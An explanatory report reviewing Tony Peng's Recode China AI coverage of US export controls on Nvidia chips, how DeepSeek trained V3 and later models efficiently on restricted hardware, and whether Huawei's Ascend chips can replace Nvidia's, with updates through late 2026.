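# Tony Peng on US export controls, Nvidia chips and China's compute constraints

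## Who is Tony Peng, and which chips can Chinese AI labs buy?

Tony Peng writes Recode China AI, an English-language newsletter about Chinese AI companies, their models and the policy around them. In *Inside DeepSeek-V3* (early January 2025), he asked whether US export controls, which require a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, were slowing Chinese AI as Washington intended. He expected Chinese labs to largely keep pace with American ones despite the controls. But he gave them only a small chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, and he did not expect any of them to release a GPT-5-level model before OpenAI or Google did.

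Peng's post is about DeepSeek-V3, a strong model that a Chinese lab trained on chips Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. He describes his newsletter as one for trending AI news and papers from China. In the DeepSeek post, he draws on the lab's technical report, press stories and other analysts' comments, then adds his own view. He doesn't name an employer, so a reader can't tell from the post whether he has a stake in any of the companies he covers.

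Two of Peng's posts from the first half of 2025 deal directly with chips. One is the DeepSeek-V3 piece, and in the other, from 17 June, he explains how Huawei trained a model with 718 billion parameters on more than 6,000 of its own Ascend chips. Around the same time, he published a translated interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and a profile of ByteDance, TikTok's parent and a large Nvidia customer. None of his titles from those months mentions the H20, the chip at the centre of that spring's policy fight, and the H200 became an issue only in December. His account of the rules therefore dates from January 2025, and much has happened since.

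### Why the type of chip matters

A language model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and running it means repeatedly multiplying large tables of numbers. AI developers use graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia first sold for video games, because they can do thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. In AI, "compute" means how much of this processing capacity a developer has.

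Training and inference require different chip capabilities. In training, which builds the model from data, thousands of GPUs each process a slice of text, then combine their corrections to the parameters before the next step. This requires fast arithmetic and high interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which chips pass data to one another. Bandwidth matters because chips sit idle while they wait for data from one another.

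Inference means running the finished model for users. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must fetch the parameters in use from memory, along with a stored record of the conversation so far. This fetching often takes longer than the arithmetic, so memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed when a model is writing. But reading a long prompt is arithmetic-heavy, because the chip processes many tokens together.

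### Two rounds of rules and the H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export office of the US Commerce Department, introduced the first controls in October 2022. A chip needed a licence if it crossed the thresholds for both arithmetic speed and interconnect bandwidth, which was set at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Nvidia's flagship H100 crossed both. Nvidia then made the H800, which kept the H100's arithmetic speed but reduced interconnect bandwidth from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s, according to figures Peng cites. He calls the H800 the best GPU that Chinese customers could get until October 2023.

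A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), effective 17 November 2023. It replaced the interconnect test with two measures. Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and it stops sellers from getting round the TPP limit with many small, efficient chips.

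Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slow its links to other chips. The H800 scores about 15,800, so Nvidia could no longer sell it to China without one. A lower tier of controls started at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2 or more.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Those numbers seem unlikely to be a coincidence. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, called this "the typical game", in which the government sets limits and new chips appear just below them.

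| Chip | TPP | Interconnect | Memory | Memory speed | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | Barred since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 GB/s | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | Legal until the October 2023 rules |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | Legal until April 2025, then under licence from that summer |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

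### The H20

The 2023 tests did not limit memory and no longer limited interconnect, so Nvidia gave the H20 plenty of both. But the H20 does arithmetic at only about 15% of the H100's speed. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, and at the same efficiency it would take roughly 18.6 million on H20s. The H20 has an edge over the H100 in generating answers, because its memory is about a fifth faster.

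Peng describes the H20, the chip that the controls left available to China, as "less capable". That's right for training but too harsh for inference. Chinese companies seem to have recognized the difference. Peng cites Financial Times figures that ByteDance and Tencent each ordered around 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, including H20s. In December 2024 the Biden administration extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips depend on, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains. But the new limits covered only memory sold separately, so a Chinese company could still get it by buying an H20 with the memory already mounted.

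In April 2025, the Institute for Progress argued in *The H20 Problem* that the sales were already illegal because a separate US rule forbids exports for use in Chinese supercomputers. The think tank wanted the bureau to send Nvidia a letter saying so. Shortly after publication, it added a note that Nvidia had just disclosed that the government had told it much the same thing. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for unsold H20 stock and purchase commitments, and eventually booked $4.5 billion.

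The ban lasted about three months. By August the US government was letting Nvidia sell the H20 again in return for 15% of the proceeds. Miller, Heim and Schneider (2025) discuss this reversal at length. According to Geopolitechs' *China’s Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*, cabinet members Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick publicly tied the approval to trade talks over rare earths. In *Back to the Future*, Rhodium Group interprets the reversal as an attempt to return to the situation before October 2022, with China dependent on American technology, and doubts that this fits Beijing's push for self-reliance.

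China's internet regulator responded quickly, summoning Nvidia on 31 July over the risk that someone could track H20s or switch them off remotely, as Tang reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (2025). By mid-August the regulator had raised the matter with more than a dozen technology firms, according to Trivium China's *Anonymous sources say USG has placed tracking devices in chip shipments* (2025). Unnamed sources told Notebookcheck that senior officials were insulted by Lutnick's 15 July remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, and that this led three agencies to jointly press companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to halt new orders. The Information reported that Nvidia then told its suppliers to suspend H20 production.

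The summer reversal led to almost no H20 sales. Nvidia reported no H20 sales to customers in China for the quarter that ended in July 2025, and about $50 million of H20 sales the next quarter.

It is hard to know from outside which of Beijing's reasons weighed most. Its public reason was security. But Beijing also resisted a different and much better chip, long after the anger at Lutnick had faded, which suggests that industrial policy weighed most.

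### The H200

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the money going to the US government (ETO, *U.S. takes a cut of H200 sales*, 2026). This was a far bigger concession than allowing H20 sales. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, and is far better for training than anything else then on sale in China. It is an H100 with more and faster memory, so it is better than the chip Washington had barred in 2022.

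The Bureau of Industry and Security turned the announcement into a rule on 15 January in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had previously presumed they would refuse a licence. Now they would judge each application for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips case by case, provided the chip was already on sale in the United States. The government collects its share through a 25% tariff, which the H200s incur when they enter the United States from a factory in Taiwan on their way to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains the detour.

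A week before the rule came out, Nusca's *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (2026) relayed reports that Beijing wanted companies to hold off on buying the chip. In mid-May, Washington cleared sales to about ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. According to China AI Dispatch, China banned a different Nvidia product the next day, a gaming chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the US rules.

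ByteDance and Tencent received the first real deliveries in the summer, roughly 10,000 H200s each, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Other firms expected shipments of similar size. Beijing still limited how the companies could deploy the chips inside China.

On 17 November 2026, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping any. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. Nvidia has also left such sales out of its forecast, as Betz reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*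 (2026).

According to the same Reuters story, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports to the mainland. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, the quarter's $2.4 billion in sales would cover fewer than 100,000 of them, so most of the stock can't be included in that figure. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if the chips were shipped there legally, Washington had already allowed the export and Beijing was keeping them from Chinese labs.

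In January 2025, Peng could reasonably treat American rules as deciding which Nvidia chips a Chinese lab had. But for much of the time since August 2025, Beijing's rules have been tighter than Washington's, at least for the H20 and H200. Washington still bars Nvidia's newest and fastest chips outright.

### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

A Chinese company that can't import a chip can rent one abroad. In June, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) summarised US guidance confirming that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world to a company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The rules didn't cover renting time on somebody else's chips in Malaysia, because the chips weren't transferred to the Chinese company. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, called this "a real tool to sidestep" the controls, and his bill to close the gap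 passed the House, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

The administration acted before the Senate did. In mid-November it released an interim rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Oddly, the text came from the Treasury and the National Security Council rather than the export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

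According to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), suppliers now need a licence for any data centre anywhere that provides more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP" to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. If aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' scores, the threshold is about 760 H100s or H200s, or about 5,000 H20s. A start-up renting a few servers stays below that, but a lab training a large model probably exceeds it.

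Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a high risk that someone will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files regular reports.

As of early December 2026 the rule is in force, but the part that matters most to Chinese labs has yet to take effect. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have a 90-day period, ending on 17 February 2027, to get a licence or cut them off, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The public can comment until mid-January, and the government can still amend the text. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, EconoTimes reported in *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

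## How did DeepSeek train a strong model on restricted chips?

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and kept the cost low mainly by reducing the arithmetic each chip had to do, which would cut costs on any hardware. DeepSeek also used networking methods that Peng doesn't mention to work around the H800's slow links to other chips.

Peng credits the low cost mostly to five techniques: a mixture-of-experts design, compressed attention memory, 8-bit training, a new way of balancing work between experts, and multi-token prediction. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from inside DeepSeek, describes the same model and explains which choices the company had to make because of its hardware.

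### Mixture of experts

An ordinary "dense" language model uses all its parameters to process each token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model splits most layers into many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. V3's router picks eight out of 256, and one further expert processes every token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, about 5.5%, for each token.

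Peng describes this as a saving "during inference", but it applies just as much to training. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, or about 222 billion operations per token for V3. Zhao and colleagues put the full count at 250 billion, including attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's dense model, needs 2,448 billion.

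The MoE design doesn't save memory, because all 671 billion parameters still have to be stored across the chips. DeepSeek spreads the experts over many GPUs, so each token has to be sent to its experts and back at nearly every layer. MoE therefore reduces arithmetic but adds traffic between chips, which is awkward on the H800 because its chip-to-chip bandwidth was reduced to comply with export controls.

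Peng is right that a router can overuse some experts, which leaves other GPUs waiting for the ones that hold the popular experts. Labs usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective (an "auxiliary loss"), but a strong penalty pushes tokens towards unsuitable experts and makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert an adjustable number, b. The router picks the eight experts with the highest s + b, where s measures how well the expert suits the token, and then weights their outputs by s alone. After each training step, b falls slightly for overloaded experts and rises slightly for underused ones. This takes almost no extra compute and would help on any chip. DeepSeek calls the method "auxiliary-loss-free", which is a slight exaggeration because it keeps a very small penalty against extreme imbalance within a single text.

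### Working around the slow links

Chips inside one server exchange data over Nvidia's NVLink, and servers are connected by a slower network, InfiniBand. For the H800, Nvidia slowed NVLink but not InfiniBand. That left NVLink with 200 GB/s in each direction, compared with 50 GB/s for each chip's InfiniBand connection.

First, DeepSeek restricted the router. It put the experts into eight groups, one per server, and let each token use experts on at most four servers. A token crosses InfiniBand once per server, then travels over NVLink to the chips that hold its experts. This halves the worst-case traffic on InfiniBand, the slower network, but it sometimes rules out experts the router would otherwise select.

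DeepSeek also wrote a training schedule, DualPipe, in which chips compute on one batch of tokens while another batch is in transit. This avoids much of the delay from moving data, but the transfers occupy up to 20 of an H800's 132 processing units. During training, DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, a common method that splits a single multiplication across several chips and needs very fast links between them.

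Avoiding tensor parallelism is the clearest response to the export controls. The routing limit would probably help on H100s too, because NVLink is faster than InfiniBand by an even wider margin on those chips. All three measures address the H800's weak point more directly than most items on Peng's list do.

Clever routing can't make up for missing chips, however. DeepSeek designed its network to support up to 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited the network to just over 2,000.

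### Eight-bit training

Labs usually train models using a 16-bit number format, BF16. DeepSeek did most of V3's large multiplications in an 8-bit format, FP8, which halves the memory those numbers take up and in theory doubles the speed. Peng cites a 2023 Microsoft paper in which FP8 ran 75% faster than BF16. He adds that DeepSeek reported "similar results", but the figure he then quotes is the theoretical doubling.

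FP8 is the only technique on Peng's list that also clearly reduces traffic on the links between chips, because it halves the data sent to the experts for each token. It would speed up H100s as well.

Training in FP8 can cause rounding errors because eight bits cover a narrow range, so one large value can make the small ones next to it round to zero. To limit these errors, DeepSeek gives every strip of 128 values its own scaling factor, and it adds up partial results at higher precision, which loses some of the speed gain. In trials on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, accuracy fell by less than 0.25% relative to BF16. According to Zhao and colleagues, nobody had trained a large open model in FP8 before V3.

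### Two techniques that mostly help inference

Multi-head latent attention shrinks the KV cache, the stored record of the conversation, by compressing each token's entry into a short list of numbers. V3 has 61 layers, and for each token, every layer stores 512 compressed numbers plus 64 for the token's position, at two bytes per number. That makes 576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token, compared with 516,096 for Llama 3.1 405B. A conversation of 128,000 tokens would take up 9 GB with V3 and 66 GB with Llama, and each chip holds 80 GB.

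Peng reports that the technique cuts memory use to 5–13% of the standard design's. This must refer to the cache, because the parameters take up as much memory as before. V3's cache is closer to 2% of the standard size, since a standard design with the same 128 attention heads would store 32,768 numbers per layer. But few labs would build such a model, and most had already moved to designs with smaller caches. Llama uses one of these designs, and V3's cache is about 14% the size of Llama's.

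Compressing and expanding the entries takes some extra arithmetic, so the technique does little to reduce the cost of training, but it helps explain DeepSeek's low prices. Peng lists V3 at $1.10 per million output tokens, compared with $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the time.

With multi-token prediction, V3 learns to predict the token after next as well as the next one. Peng, who credits Meta with the idea, presents it as a way to get more out of each training text. DeepSeek can also use the extra predictor to speed up text generation by guessing a token ahead and having the full model check the guess. The guess is right 80–90% of the time, and V3 generates text 1.8 times as fast. The extra layer adds computation to training, so this technique can't explain the low GPU-hour count either, except by helping V3 learn more from the same data.

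### What the "196" measures

Peng cites a researcher's estimate that DeepSeek increased the training computation it got from each H800 GPU-hour by 60% within six months. The researcher multiplied active parameters by training tokens and divided by GPU-hours. V2, DeepSeek's previous-generation model, took 172,800 GPU-hours per trillion tokens.

- V3: 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ÷ 2.788 million = 196 × 10¹⁵
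- V2: 21 billion × 1 trillion ÷ 172,800 = 121 × 10¹⁵

Dividing 196 by 121 gives 1.62, hence the 60%. Training arithmetic grows roughly in line with active parameters times tokens, so the comparison measures work per chip per hour. It doesn't measure quality, since a lab could score 196 while training a useless model on bad text.

The two runs also aren't quite comparable, because V3's hours cover every stage of training and V2's cover only pre-training, the long main stage. V3's pre-training took 2.664 million hours, according to the DeepSeek passage quoted in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. With that figure, V3 scores 206 and the gain rises to 69%. But counting parameters ignores much of the arithmetic in attention, which was a larger share of the computation in V2 than in V3. If we instead use Zhao and colleagues' count of operations per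 token (155 billion for V2), the gain drops to about 55%.

60% is a fair rough figure for throughput. It is harder to say how much of that reflects better engineering, because DeepSeek trained V2 in BF16 and V3 mostly in FP8.

The 39% that Peng quotes for model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is nearly the same measurement in other units. MFU is the share of a chip's theoretical peak that a training run puts to use. An H800 peaks at about 989 trillion BF16 operations a second, so the sum is:

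250 billion × 14.8 trillion ÷ (2.664 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion) = 39%

Peng's number matches the figure in a small code repository, *DPSKV3MFU* by feifeibear (2025). Baobao Algorithm Notes preferred 36.2% in *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3* and treated 39.0% as an upper bound. DeepSeek's engineers later published a measured 38.9%, so the outside estimate was very accurate.

Meta reached 38–43% with Llama 3.1 on H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), so DeepSeek's 39% isn't exceptional. DeepSeek's figure is also measured against the BF16 peak, although V3 did most of its multiplications in FP8, which has twice the peak. Against the FP8 peak, it would be just under 20%.

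### The comparison with Llama 3.1

Peng points out that Llama 3.1 405B has fewer parameters than V3 but took about 11 times the GPU-hours. The numbers are right, but total parameters are the wrong thing to compare. *The DeepSeek Series* explains that DeepSeek has long measured training compute as the number of operations per token multiplied by the number of tokens, and this measure accounts for the gap.

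| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama ÷ V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Operations per token | 250 billion | 2,448 billion | 9.8 |
| Total operations | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 10.3 |
| GPU-hours | 2.788 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) | 11.1 |

Almost all of the difference comes from the sparse design. Per GPU-hour, DeepSeek's chips did only about 7% more useful arithmetic than Meta's, even with a number format (FP8) that is twice as fast in theory. The figures are too limited to establish why, but traffic between experts and the H800's slow links probably offset much of FP8's speed gain.

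V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on benchmarks with a tenth of the arithmetic. But the comparison favors DeepSeek because Meta chose a dense design, and sparse models take fewer GPU-hours to train wherever the lab is. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, an American MoE model, took 2.1 million H100-hours.

### What "under $6 million" pays for

The exact figure is $5,576,000, which Willison picked out as the most interesting detail of the release. It is an estimate of what renting the chips for the final run would cost, based on 2.788 million GPU-hours at $2 each. The rate is reasonable. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists Olmo 3.1, a smaller open model, at about 1.376 million H100-hours and $2.75 million, which is also about $2 an hour.

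But DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, 2,048 H800s would cost about $51 million before servers, networking and electricity. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* put the company's total hardware spending well above $500 million and noted that multi-head latent attention alone took a team several months of work and GPU time. The $5.6 million excludes all these costs, other salaries and failed experiments.

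Peng doesn't mention these omissions, and he ends his post by saying that DeepSeek built V3 "at just 1/10th the cost". That holds for the final run, since Llama's would cost about $62 million at $2 an hour. But the ratio is a poor guide to what a competitor would have to spend to reach the same point.

Peng's second example of cheap training is Yi-Lightning, from 01.AI, the start-up of the computer scientist Lee Kai-fu. He writes that it reportedly rivalled GPT-4o and cost only $3 million to develop. He gives no GPU-hours or hourly rate, so readers can't check the figure as they can V3's. At $2 an hour, $3 million would buy 1.5 million GPU-hours if all of it were spent on GPU time.

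The engineering makes a low training cost plausible. According to the *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024), 01.AI also used a mixture of experts, though it balanced them with the penalties that DeepSeek had mostly dropped. Three in four attention layers process only nearby text, and the rest share cache entries. Together, these choices cut cache memory by up to 82.8%. 01.AI tried splitting its experts more finely but stopped when training slowed too much.

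The claim about quality rests largely on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Yi-Lightning entered in sixth place in October 2024. 01.AI acknowledged a notable gap between that ranking and the model's scores on academic benchmarks, and attributed the gap to a focus on practical use.

### DeepSeek's 2026 models

In its model card, DeepSeek (2026) dates V4 to 24 April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion (about 3%) per token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Multiplying active parameters by training tokens gives about three times the training compute of V3, so DeepSeek has used its efficiency gains to do larger training runs.

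*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the mixture of experts, the balancing method and multi-token prediction, but drops the four-server limit on routing. DeepSeek splits the experts into small "waves", so that one wave computes while the next wave's tokens are still arriving. It has tested this on Nvidia and Huawei chips. Its engineers calculate that each GB/s of bandwidth is enough to keep communication from slowing about 6.1 trillion operations a second. A chip doing 1,000 trillion operations a second would need about 163 GB/s. An H800 has that much bandwidth within a server but less than a third of it between servers.

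V4 also replaces V3's attention design. It merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens, and in some layers it then uses only the most relevant merged entries. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2, an already efficient successor to V3, needs.

V4.1-Flash followed in September. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters that uses 8 billion per input token and 16 billion per output token. Its main cache takes 890 bytes per token, about 1/79 of V3's, partly because DeepSeek now stores the entries in 4 bits. DeepSeek dropped multi-token prediction from the main training run and trains a separate drafting module afterwards. The base model roughly matches V4-Pro's base model with a third of the parameters. DeepSeek (2026) announced that it would send all V4-Pro requests to the smaller model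 until V4.1-Pro launched. An October update brought V4.1-Flash closer to frontier models, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry*.

The savings appear mainly in the price of cached input. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) lists off-peak rates per million tokens of $0.003 for cached input and $0.60 for output. Both double at peak times. Peng's figures for V3 were $0.07 and $1.10. Cached input is now 12 to 23 times cheaper than it was on V3, which matters most for AI agents that reread the same files all day, while output at peak times costs slightly more.

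## Can Huawei's Ascend chips replace Nvidia's?

Huawei's Ascend chips can already replace Nvidia's for running finished models. They are much weaker at pre-training, the long main stage of building a model, though at least one large Chinese company besides Huawei says it has pre-trained a model on domestic chips. The bigger problem is that Huawei can't make nearly enough Ascend chips.

Peng titled his June 2025 post *How Huawei Trains DeepSeek-R1-Class LLMs Using Its Own Ascend Chips*. "R1-class" means comparable in quality to R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025. Huawei's own tests support the comparison. Its model, Pangu Ultra MoE, scored 81.3% on the 2024 AIME maths competition, against R1's 79.8%, and 75.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, against R1's 71.5%. It scored slightly lower than R1 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test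 (64.3% against 65.9%).

### How Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE

In *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei's Pangu team described a mixture-of-experts model that uses 39 billion of its 718 billion parameters for each token.

Training many candidate models to find the best shape would have cost too much, so the team built a simulator of the Ascend 910B. They used it to test about 10,000 combinations of depth, width and number of experts, estimating how long the chips would spend on arithmetic, reading memory and exchanging data for each one. Its estimates were later found to be about 10% too low when compared with real training steps, at 15.49 seconds against a measured 17.20 on the full cluster. An error of that kind matters little for ranking shapes.

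The winning design for Ascend is close to DeepSeek-V3 but slightly wider. It has 61 layers and represents each token with 7,680 numbers, compared with V3's 7,168. One of the seven runners-up has exactly V3's dimensions. The extra width suits Ascend chips because they have a lot of arithmetic speed relative to their bandwidth, and widening a model adds more arithmetic than data traffic.

To reduce communication, Huawei changed how tokens reach their experts. Usually, a chip sends a separate copy of a token to each of the token's eight experts, and many of those copies cross the slow links between servers. Huawei spread each set of experts over four servers and sent each token once to each of the other three, where chips passed it on over the faster links inside the server. Each token then crosses the slow links three times instead of up to eight, and the router can still pick any expert.

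Huawei then overlapped most of the remaining communication with computation. Training has a forward pass, which produces predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates corrections to the parameters. While the chips computed the forward pass for one batch, they transferred data for another batch's backward pass, and vice versa. As a result, 95% of communication happened during computation. DeepSeek's DualPipe schedule works similarly, but it doubles the memory each chip needs for the parameters.

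Memory was tight because the backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Labs often discard these results and recompute whole layers later. Huawei recomputed only the results that take up a lot of memory but are quick to recompute. It moved one set that was slow to recompute into the server's ordinary memory and fetched it back just before the chip needed it.

Together with other fixes, these changes raised MFU from 18.9% to 30.0%. The largest single gain came from fixing a delay in each server's ordinary processors, which had been sending instructions too slowly and leaving the Ascends idle.

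The experiment establishes that a company can train a large, competitive model on Ascend chips. But 30% of a slow chip's peak is still slow. Huawei's cluster processed 1.46 million tokens a second, or about 240 per chip. DeepSeek's H800s averaged about 1,540 each when pre-training V3:

14.8 trillion tokens ÷ (2.664 million GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 1,540

By this measure, one H800 did the work of about six Ascends, partly because DeepSeek trained in FP8, a format the older Ascends don't support. At Huawei's speed, 6,000 Ascends would need about 117 days to process V3's training data, compared with the roughly 54 days DeepSeek took with a third as many chips.

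That comparison leaves out breakdowns and chip prices. Also, Huawei's own engineers ran the job on hardware they knew well, so the result is weak evidence of how an outside customer would fare.

### Pre-training outside Huawei

The Financial Times reported in *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips* (2025) that persistent technical problems had stopped DeepSeek from training R2, its planned successor to R1, on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still couldn't complete a training run, according to the research group Epoch AI. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. One of the newspaper's sources said the problems were the main reason R2 missed its May launch.

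It's less clear how DeepSeek trained V4. Reuters reported that it used Ascend chips for some of the training, but "training" could mean any stage. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, concludes that the evidence doesn't show DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei hardware.

The best evidence since Pangu comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company that says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model uses about 48 billion parameters per token and was trained on 35 trillion tokens, so Cunningham estimates that training took 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or about 10²⁵, operations. That is about three times V3's training compute.

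Meituan didn't name the chips, but it disclosed that they have less memory than an H800. That rules out Huawei's 910C and 950 and suggests the older 910B or a rival Chinese chip. Cunningham estimates that the run would take about 33 days on 50,000 such chips. Meituan reports that it never had to roll the model back to an earlier state, which is impressive for a cluster that size, but it hasn't published the run's duration or MFU. LongCat performs far below frontier models.

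DeepSeek reportedly plans to try Ascend again. In early November 2026, a Chinese press report citing unnamed industry sources said the lab planned to train V5 on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The Chinese text, on 东方财富网's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026), specifies pre-training. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) identifies the chip as the Ascend 950. DeepSeek should have better odds than it had with R2, since the 950 supports FP8 and the lab has had another year and a half to learn Huawei's software.

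It may not have enough chips, though. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of the better 950s would take about 49 days to pre-train a model the size of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. The same number of Nvidia's GB300s would take about five days. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder told investors in July that the lab had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips. If those were all 950s and were used for nothing else, a run of that size would take about five months. The experiments before a final run usually need several times more compute than the run itself.

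### Post-training

Post-training adapts a pre-trained model, for example by teaching it to follow instructions or reason through problems. Some post-training, such as reinforcement learning, closely resembles inference because the chips spend most of their time generating answers for the lab to score. Fine-tuning every parameter is much closer to pre-training because the chips must compute corrections and share them across the cluster.

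A team including Huawei did the harder kind in 2026. It updated all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to Shenzhen's government, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The technical report, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), comes from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute. The team wanted to improve the model at operations research, which covers problems such as scheduling and transport planning, and raised its average score from 70.2% to 77.3%.

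With publicly available training code, the team reached an MFU of only 11.67%. Communication took up 52% of the chips' working time. V4's sparse attention, which looks only at the most relevant earlier tokens, accounted for about a quarter of the rest, and during it the chips' arithmetic units sat mostly idle while they waited for scattered pieces of data. The team raised MFU to 34.22% by reorganising the communication and building an AI agent, AuraKernel, to rewrite slow low-level programs for the chip.

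That is better than Huawei managed with Pangu, and on a harder model. But after extra training on specialist documents, the team used only 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, whereas DeepSeek had pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. Failures are far less likely to accumulate in a short run on 1,000 chips. When the news broke in June, Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, still described Chinese chipmakers as struggling with training.

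### Inference

Ascend is strongest at inference. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released its code for running V4.1-Flash on the Ascend 950 and said the chips were already handling substantial live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens. The median user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token, and answers then arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

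Those are good speeds for any chip, but according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), the system had already processed 97.2% of the input tokens and could reuse the results. An average prompt therefore had only about 2,800 new tokens to process. DeepSeek also didn't say what share of its total traffic runs on Ascend.

Cunningham estimates that a GB300 delivers about three times the inference throughput of an Ascend 950DT, the version in DeepSeek's test, but eight to ten times the training throughput. The gap is smaller in inference because generating text depends heavily on memory speed, and the GB300's memory is only about twice as fast. The two chips use about the same energy per generated token.

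### Why Huawei can't make enough chips

Epoch AI puts the Ascend 950 at roughly half the speed of Nvidia's 2022 H100 in FP8 arithmetic, with similar memory speed. DeepSeek's researchers had rated the older 910C at 60% of an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, so the 950 is not a large improvement in raw speed. Huawei seems to have designed it largely around what Chinese factories can produce.

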